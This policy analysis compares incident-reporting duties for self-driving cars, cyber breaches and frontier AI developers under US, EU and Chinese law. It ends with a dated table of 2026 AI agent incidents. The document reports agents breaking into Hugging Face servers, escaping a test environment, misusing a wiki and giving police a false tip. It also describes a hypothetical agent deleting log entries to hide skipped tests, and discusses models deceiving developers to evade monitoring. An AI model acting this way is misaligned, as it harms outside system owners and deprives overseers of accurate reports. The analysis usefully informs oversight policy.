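The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of a crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company has to report even if it hasn't verified the claim. These triggers leave much less room for interpretation than the word "significant" in the October 2026 guidance on AI agents. But the duty covers only what a company learns. A company must update a filed report if new information arrives, but under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it doesn't have to look for more.

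Earlier versions of the crash-reporting rule for self-driving cars gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. Companies complained that this meant keeping staff on call at weekends, and NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days anyway, so in 2025 it extended the deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes to report. This saved paperwork, but it also removed a written statement that could later show a company had lied. When a company files nothing, the agency can't tell whether it had no crashes, didn't notice one or withheld a report.

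In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses, which would have meant more work for companies, or independent verification, which would have delayed reports. Instead, it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

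The agency expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that each takes about two hours, for a total labor cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report. If these estimates are right, almost all of a carmaker's cost of reporting (R) comes from what may follow, such as a lawsuit, a recall or bad publicity.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

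Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The version of the order then in force required the company to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update within ten days. Cruise filed both but did not mention the dragging in either.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before it dragged a pedestrian, and that they had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators,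 and did not find that staff had meant to deceive them.

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Some of this might have happened even if the reports had been complete, because the crash itself was serious.

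Cruise met its deadlines, so a regulator that only counted reports would have found nothing wrong. The company couldn't have hidden the crash, which left a badly injured victim on a city street, but its own recordings held the clearest evidence of what the car did after it first stopped. An AI developer could similarly report that an agent had entered another company's server and leave out what the agent did there. The victim might never find out, because the developer would have the agent's logs.

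### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

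If that explanation is true, it could be a good defense, because the deadline runs from the day Tesla learned of a crash, not the day it happened. A report filed six months after a crash may have been on time if Tesla's systems had failed to flag the crash until then, but it was almost six months late if an employee saw the data in the first week. Tesla holds most of the evidence about when it learned of each crash.

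NHTSA therefore had to ask Tesla for it. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash and what its employees did to discover some of them. It also asked for a list of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. NHTSA wrote that, as it understood, some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes hadn't done so, and Tesla was going back through the older data. NHTSA also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla hadn't reported it. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as evidence that the system was off.

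The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series. A single report that was 180 days late could cost about $5 million. If all 123 reports broke the rule, the total would reach the cap once each was about 41 days late. This penalty is far higher than the $1 million maximum in California's law on frontier developers, and it grows with the delay. But companies can pay much less than the maximum, as Cruise did with its $1.5 million penalty. The audit was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

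### Why crash counts don't rank safety

NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links to its cars may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Some cars send their maker crash data almost immediately. Others send little or nothing, so the maker depends on the owner to tell it about a crash. An owner who calls about a dented car may not mention that the driver assistance was on, and then the maker may have no reason to file a report.

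In June 2022, NHTSA published its first figures, which showed that companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems since the previous July. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90, although Honda had several times as many cars with such systems on the road. Tesla may have reported more crashes because its cars send back a lot of data, but its system may also have been more dangerous, or its drivers may have used it more. The counts alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

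Dividing the counts by miles driven wouldn't make them comparable either, because a maker that hears about few of its crashes would still look safer than it is, just like an AI developer that rarely searches its logs. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, and it says the program isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and they seem to work well for that. The agency says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. But it publishes the data every month, and a customer or journalist who wants to know which car is safest will probably compare the counts anyway. People would probably use a public register of AI incidents the same way.

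### When a company decides that a hack is material

The rules on cyberattacks give companies more discretion. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring US public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule remained in force in the fall of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

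Suppose three companies discover identical breaches on the same day. One decides after two days that the breach is material, another decides the same after six weeks, and the third concludes that it isn't material. The first two have four business days from their decision to disclose the breach, so the public hears about one more than a month before the other. The third company files nothing, and nobody outside sees its reasoning. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", so it could challenge the six-week delay, but it would first need to know when the company understood what had happened.

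Whether a breach is material also depends on the company's size. A breach that costs $20 million is probably material to a company with $100 million in annual revenue, but may not be to one with $200 billion. The largest companies can therefore lawfully leave out incidents that a small one would have to disclose. That is reasonable in a rule for investors, but it would be a poor way to choose which AI incidents the public hears about, because the harm to outsiders has little to do with the developer's revenue.

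Some companies use their discretion to report rather than stay silent. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken into the email accounts of some of its senior executives. It had discovered the breach only a week earlier, and it said the attack had no material impact on its operations. Other companies made similar filings. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to put such disclosures under a different heading, so that investors wouldn't mistake them for material incidents. These companies were reporting in doubtful cases, as American banks did with suspicious transactions. A company that expects the news to come out anyway loses little by filing early. There is no count of the companies that chose not to file.

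Companies can also disclose an incident in a way that makes it sound minor. In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast a total of about $7 million, accusing them of playing down breaches linked to the hack of the software company SolarWinds. According to the SEC, Unisys, which paid $4 million of this, had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew hackers had got in. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their statements predated the four-day rule, and the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors.

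### A law that has yet to produce a report

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Until then, the federal government had mostly relied on companies to volunteer information. The law followed major attacks on SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Once CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule, companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

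CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline for the final version, and then its own target of September 2026. The rule went to the White House budget office on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). So more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, no company had a duty to report under it. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

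Part of the difficulty is deciding who and what the rule should cover. The proposal would bind about 316,000 organizations, which industry and members of Congress called too broad. It would require reports only of "substantial" incidents. An incident could qualify by causing a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on safety, significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a supplier. Company lawyers can argue over what counts as "substantial", "serious" or "significant". The government has also had to fit the rule around existing reporting duties, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said had received "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

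NHTSA moved much faster. It already had the legal power it needed, and its order applied to crashes that companies learned of ten or more days after receiving the order. It also had to deal with only about a hundred companies. There are even fewer frontier developers, so a regulator could plausibly name each of them.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
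| NHTSA's order | The company hears of a crash, even from an unverified claim | 5 days for serious crashes | The public, apart from redactions |
| SEC rule | The company decides that an incident is material | 4 business days | The public |
| CIRCIA (proposed) | The company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has happened | 72 hours | The government |

CIRCIA's enforcement also looks weak. If CISA suspects that a company has withheld a report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the Justice Department can take it to court. Lying to the agency is a crime, but the law sets no fine for failing to report. If a company that stays silent and gets caught only has to hand over the report it owed, its loss on being caught (S) equals the cost of reporting (R). Withholding then costs p × R on average, where p is the chance of being caught.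 That is less than R unless the company is certain to be caught. The law does reduce R by limiting the use of these reports in lawsuits, and a separate 2015 law protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats.

### When somebody else knows

In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked more than 1,500 victims worldwide. Over the next seven months, agents compared the attacks they saw there with the reports law enforcement had received, and found that only about 20 percent of the victims had come forward. Many victims had no legal duty to report, so the figure describes a largely voluntary system. It is still one of the best measurements of how many cyberattacks go unreported, because it is based on what agents saw in the attackers' own network.

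Attackers can also expose a victim that stays silent. Ransomware gangs often publish the names of companies that refuse to pay. In November 2023 one gang complained to the SEC that a victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed its breach, although the four-day rule had not yet taken effect. But a company that pays may be able to buy the gang's silence, which is a good reason for CIRCIA to require reports of ransom payments as well as attacks.

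In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, disguised the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. It disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

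At least one outsider always knows about a cyberattack, but when an AI agent misbehaves only on its developer's own servers, outsiders may not know.

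## Which AI developers must report incidents now, and what lets them stay out?

By December 2026, a company that develops AI models could have to report incidents under laws in the European Union, China and California. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the reporting duty in Illinois probably starts the same day. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Most of these rules require a report only after someone has been harmed. If an agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers and hurts nobody, the developer usually doesn't have to report it.

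### The laws side by side

Most laws aimed at frontier developers identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them, measured in operations (the individual calculations that chips perform).

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Published? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
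| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | No | Set by each member state |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymized yearly totals | $1 million per violation |
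| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | The department may share it with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at imminent risk | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | Only anonymized yearly totals | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
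| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of networks in mainland China | Cybersecurity incident above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 for most others | Cyberspace regulators, sector regulators or police | No | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |

Sources disagree about two of the American entries. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a cap of $1 million per violation. For Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core duties, including incident reports, from January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* attaches that date to the safety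 plans that developers must publish and to their first outside audits. Its section on incident reports gives no date, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the duty to report incidents seems to start then.

Only Europe's fine for general-purpose models rises with a company's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million there and $1 million in California. In the earlier example, where reporting costs a firm $5 million and a withheld report has a one in five chance of coming to light, the penalty must exceed $25 million for reporting to be cheaper. Europe's maximum exceeds that once a company's revenue reaches about $830 million. Every state's maximum is far below $25 million, even for a repeat violation. Actual fines may be far lower than these maximums.

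### Harm as the trigger

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list is broad, but it covers only harm that has already happened.

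California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
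- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Illinois copied the four triggers almost word for word, and Gluck finds that New York's definitions are identical.

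Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of a disaster that kills dozens of people. Suppose an engineer finds that a coding agent has been deleting entries from its own activity log, apparently to hide that it skipped some tests. The agent has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring. But the developer's lawyers decide first whether hiding skipped tests shows that much risk, and they could reasonably say no.

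The table applies the definitions to invented events. The last column uses a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to show how a law without a harm requirement would treat them.

| Event | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | No report | Report |
| A test agent breaks into another company's server and damages nothing | Probably no report | Only if it also deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose | Report |
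| A chatbot's bad advice contributes to a user's death | Report, if the link is clear enough | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| An agent escapes its operator's control and injures a patient | Report | Report | Report |
| A model hides a serious attempt to gain power from its monitors | No report | Report | Report |

The EU's definition of an incident covers ordinary failures that hurt people, while the US states' definition covers disasters and some of their warning signs. Neither covers the theft of model weights unless something worse follows, and a thief may take months to use them.

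SB 53 defines a critical safety incident differently in its whistleblower and reporting chapters. A theft of model weights counts under the whistleblower chapter if it leads to property damage, but the reporting chapter requires death or bodily injury. An employee could therefore be responsible for managing what the law calls a critical safety incident even though the company does not have to report it.

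Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, that models have now gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such access alone meets none of California's four reporting triggers. They call the law a critical first step but say California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

### Staying under the thresholds

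In all three American states, the duty begins when a developer trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers may be very capable, but the computing power used to train the larger model probably doesn't count towards the smaller one's total.

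Europe's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by keeping a model just under the threshold. However, the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but only a "large frontier developer" faces a civil penalty for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model and sells nothing therefore has a legal duty to report but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it can also miss a fast-growing company. If a company earns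 $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, it becomes large only in January 2029, so it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for withholding a report in the summer of 2028.

Illinois has the same gap, at least in the version of its bill that the Senate passed. That version sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large developers. New York exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research.

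California may change its thresholds. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets these definitions. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could bring more companies under the law without adding the harmless events that the law now leaves out.

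### Internal use, tests and the starting clock

Developers use their most capable models internally before they release them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A provider that uses a model only for internal work may also fall outside the Act, if that work isn't essential to a product it sells and doesn't affect people's rights.

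The American state laws cover internal use. Developers must state in their incident reports whether the event involved it, and large developers must regularly send the authorities summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Under SB 53, these summaries are confidential, and officials may read them only if they have a specific need to. The summaries could reveal a problem that never became an incident, but the developer writes the assessments, chooses what to test for, and can propose a different schedule.

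The states also exclude deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That makes sense, because a model that lies in a test of whether it will lie has not created an emergency. The exclusion is harder to apply when the test is for something else. If a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills and the agent leaves the test network and conceals what it did, the developer could argue that a hacking test naturally elicits concealment. An official could answer that the test was not designed to elicit deception. The official's reading seems closer to the text, but no court has yet had to settle the question.

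A developer can also delay a report by delaying its discovery of the incident. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident. As with the materiality rule for hacked companies, a developer that spends two months deciding whether an event meets the definition can say that it discovered the incident only at the end. This is harder in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by postponing its own conclusion. None of the three laws specifies how hard a developer must look for such facts.

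SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and it doesn't count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk. A developer that runs a model for a defense agency under a contract that forbids disclosure might not have to tell California about an incident in that work.

### Location

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. A developer can stay out by not offering the model in Europe, which means giving up its customers there.

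New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such condition, and Gluck notes that the state's governor presented it as a blueprint beyond California's borders. New York's condition excludes few widely sold models, since nearly all of them have users in the state. The practical limit is enforcement, because California's attorney general can easily sue a developer in San Francisco but would find it much harder to collect a fine from one in Hangzhou with no American office.

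New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contact people before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so, like an airline or nuclear regulator, it will know which large firms owe it reports. Unlike with a license, the state can't refuse the statement because a developer has a bad safety record. The penalty for operating without a filed statement is $1,000 a day. California's SB 53 has no register, so the state has no official list of the companies that might be withholding reports.

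### What declining Europe's code achieves

Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't define "undue delay". The EU therefore sponsored a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to fixed deadlines for a first report, counted from the day they become aware that their model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | First report within |
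|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also promise to update their report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They agree to look for incidents as well, for example by following news coverage and making it easy for customers to report problems.

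Most large Western developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still report incidents, because that duty comes from the Act. But it loses a convenient way to prove that it complies. Signatories can point to the code, and the Commission mainly checks whether they follow it. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information. The Commission can also demand documents, examine a model itself and fine a provider that obstructs it. Its power to fine these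 providers began in August 2026.

Still, a company that doesn't sign the code has more room to argue. Suppose two developers learn on the same day that their models contributed to a death. The signatory has ten days to report it. The other reports it after 25 days and says it needed the time to investigate. The Commission could cite the code's deadline as evidence of undue delay, and it might well win, but it would have to make the case. The non-signatory could also choose not to report stolen weights, since the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them.

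Europe has a voluntary scheme on top of a rule that applies to all companies. Companies that decline to join the scheme must still follow the rule, though they can choose how to interpret it.

The reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans, is more precise but has been delayed. The EU postponed the rules for these uses to December 2, 2027, so until then a developer whose hiring software breaks anti-discrimination law has no duty under the AI Act to report the violation. The EU also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028.

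### China's duties

China has no single law on frontier developers, and its rules don't depend on computing power or revenue. Since November 2025, operators of networks in mainland China have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a set size. An incident qualifies, for instance, if it leaks the personal data of at least a million people or causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The definition includes harm from software faults as well as attacks, so it could cover an incident in which an AI system destroys a company's data.

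The rules also allow a lighter penalty, or none, for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. An operator that caused serious harm by reporting late, falsely or not at all should receive a heavier penalty. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, those who come forward should likewise face lower penalties than those who get caught.

Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to act on illegal content and to report both the content and users who break the law with the service. Because China treats some political speech as illegal, these duties serve censorship as well as safety. The 2023 rules don't apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a Chinese laboratory whose unreleased model deceived its engineers. The cybersecurity rules probably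 wouldn't either, unless the model damaged a network or its data.

### The federal government's unenforced duty

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

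He then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In mid-October, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or firms that refuse to accept responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their statement implies that companies owe the government incident reports, but it attached no penalty, and no law defines which incidents it covers or when a report counts as late.

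A company that reads the warning can't tell what would happen if it didn't report. The consequences may be serious, because the government buys AI services and has several agencies that can investigate a company. There could also be no consequences, as a company with good political connections might expect. This uncertainty may scare cautious firms into reporting but have little effect on bold ones, so the government would hear mainly from the firms it needed to worry about least.

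One of the task force's vice chairs, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, took on building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system didn't exist when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, and members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. The task force gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027.

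State law could eventually make a federal protocol binding on some companies. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rule if its standards are at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. A developer that fails to do so breaks California law, even if the federal government made the document voluntary. Illinois has a similar clause but accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

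### The bills before Congress

Three proposals for a federal duty attracted the most attention in 2026.

| Proposal | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | Developers that the Commerce Department designates by what their models can do | Attempts to escape control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | No clause displacing state AI laws |
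| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July) | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, most of which need no harm | 72 hours | Replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft (shared by November) | Developers of very large models with AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | Overrides some state rules on the same three subjects |

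Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has the broadest trigger. A developer would have to report behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it shouldn't have, even if the attempt fails. The bill excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the model is in live use or the behavior indicates what the model would do in live use. This exclusion is narrower than California's.

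Developers would also have to report certain capabilities before any incident occurred, such as a model's ability to help people build biological weapons they otherwise couldn't. Under the bill, they would have to report serious national security incidents that only luck prevented, for example if a stranger happened to unplug the server just before the model caused one. This clause wouldn't apply if the developer's own safeguard had stopped the model, though the attempt might still count as evading control.

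That breadth could bring in too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 contains an attempt to get around a safeguard. That developer would have 3,650 events to report a year. Three such developers would file more reports than the road safety agency expects each year from all the companies under its crash order. The bill requires the Commerce Department to minimize undue burden when it writes the detailed rules, so it could let developers group minor events together, but officials would have to define which events are minor.

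Moran's bill combines this wide duty with strong protection for developers that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the report to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and plaintiffs could still sue if they found evidence elsewhere. The department could inspect records and issue subpoenas. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $2 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. In the $5 million example, withholding a report for 13 days could bring a fine of up to $26 million, and the maximum fine would make reporting cheaper than withholding.

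Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It has no revenue test for incident reports, and its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to weights and loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. These provisions would close two of the largest gaps in SB 53. But unlike Moran's bill, the act gave the Commerce Department no power to demand documents, so officials would have had to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

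Anthropic's draft would cover fewer companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes rules for only the largest developers, with thresholds taken from a framework Anthropic published in June. A startup that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned nothing and spent $600 million a year on research would have to report under the FRONTIER Act. California already requires such a startup to report, though it sets no fine for failing to. Under Anthropic's thresholds, it would not have to report. But the draft would require outside evaluators to review each covered developer regularly and report imminent risks themselves, so the developer alone would not decide whether the government hears about them.

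The main dispute is how federal law should treat state law. Developers have an interest in a single rule, because from 2027 one incident could require reports to four state bodies on two deadlines. For incident reports, though, this burden looks small. The three states use nearly the same definition and require nearly the same facts, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all of them. A stronger argument against separate state rules is that they may diverge later.

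By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Under that version, a shorter federal deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, and a state could still set a deadline of 24 hours. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

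She may not need him, because Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Moran now co-chairs a cross-party caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. Until there is a law, the caucus plans to learn about malfunctions from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, which again depends on somebody deciding to talk. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and by the time they do, New York's duty to report will be in force.

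## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who reports, and when?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into or misused computer systems unrelated to their tasks. Most of the known cases became public between July and October. For some of them, the dates are good enough to work out how long the developer took to notice and then to tell anyone.

### Eleven incidents and their dates

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

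Other incidents involving OpenAI were less severe. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) counts 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a pre-release OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

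OpenAI has also said that its agents interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of two US agencies, the SEC and the Census Bureau. An outside laboratory, Transluce, found that agents presumably linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack the Education Department's site. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports both cases. Another OpenAI incident is known as RubyGems, after a library of software packages.

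Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The table also includes the company's visa applications and its false tip to Philadelphia police. Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

A cell is empty where the accounts give no date. In the regulator column, "EU" means the European Commission and "White House" means the Super Intelligence Force. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

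| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Regulator told | Public learned | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | By July 21 (EU) | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | The victim |
| OpenAI: German wiki | May 11–July 2 | | | | Early September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | | | | By October 19 | |
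| OpenAI: GitHub post | | | | | July 20 | The developer |
| OpenAI: SEC and Census Bureau | | | | | By October | The developer |
| Probably OpenAI: Education Department | | | | | By October | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | | | | | | |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | July | | By July 30 (EU) | July 30 | The developer |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May; August 2025 or 2026 | Late September | October 8 | October 9 (White House) | October 9 | The developer |
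| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 (White House) | October 9 | The developer |
| Meta: tests before release | | | | | Between July 21 and August 26 | The developer |

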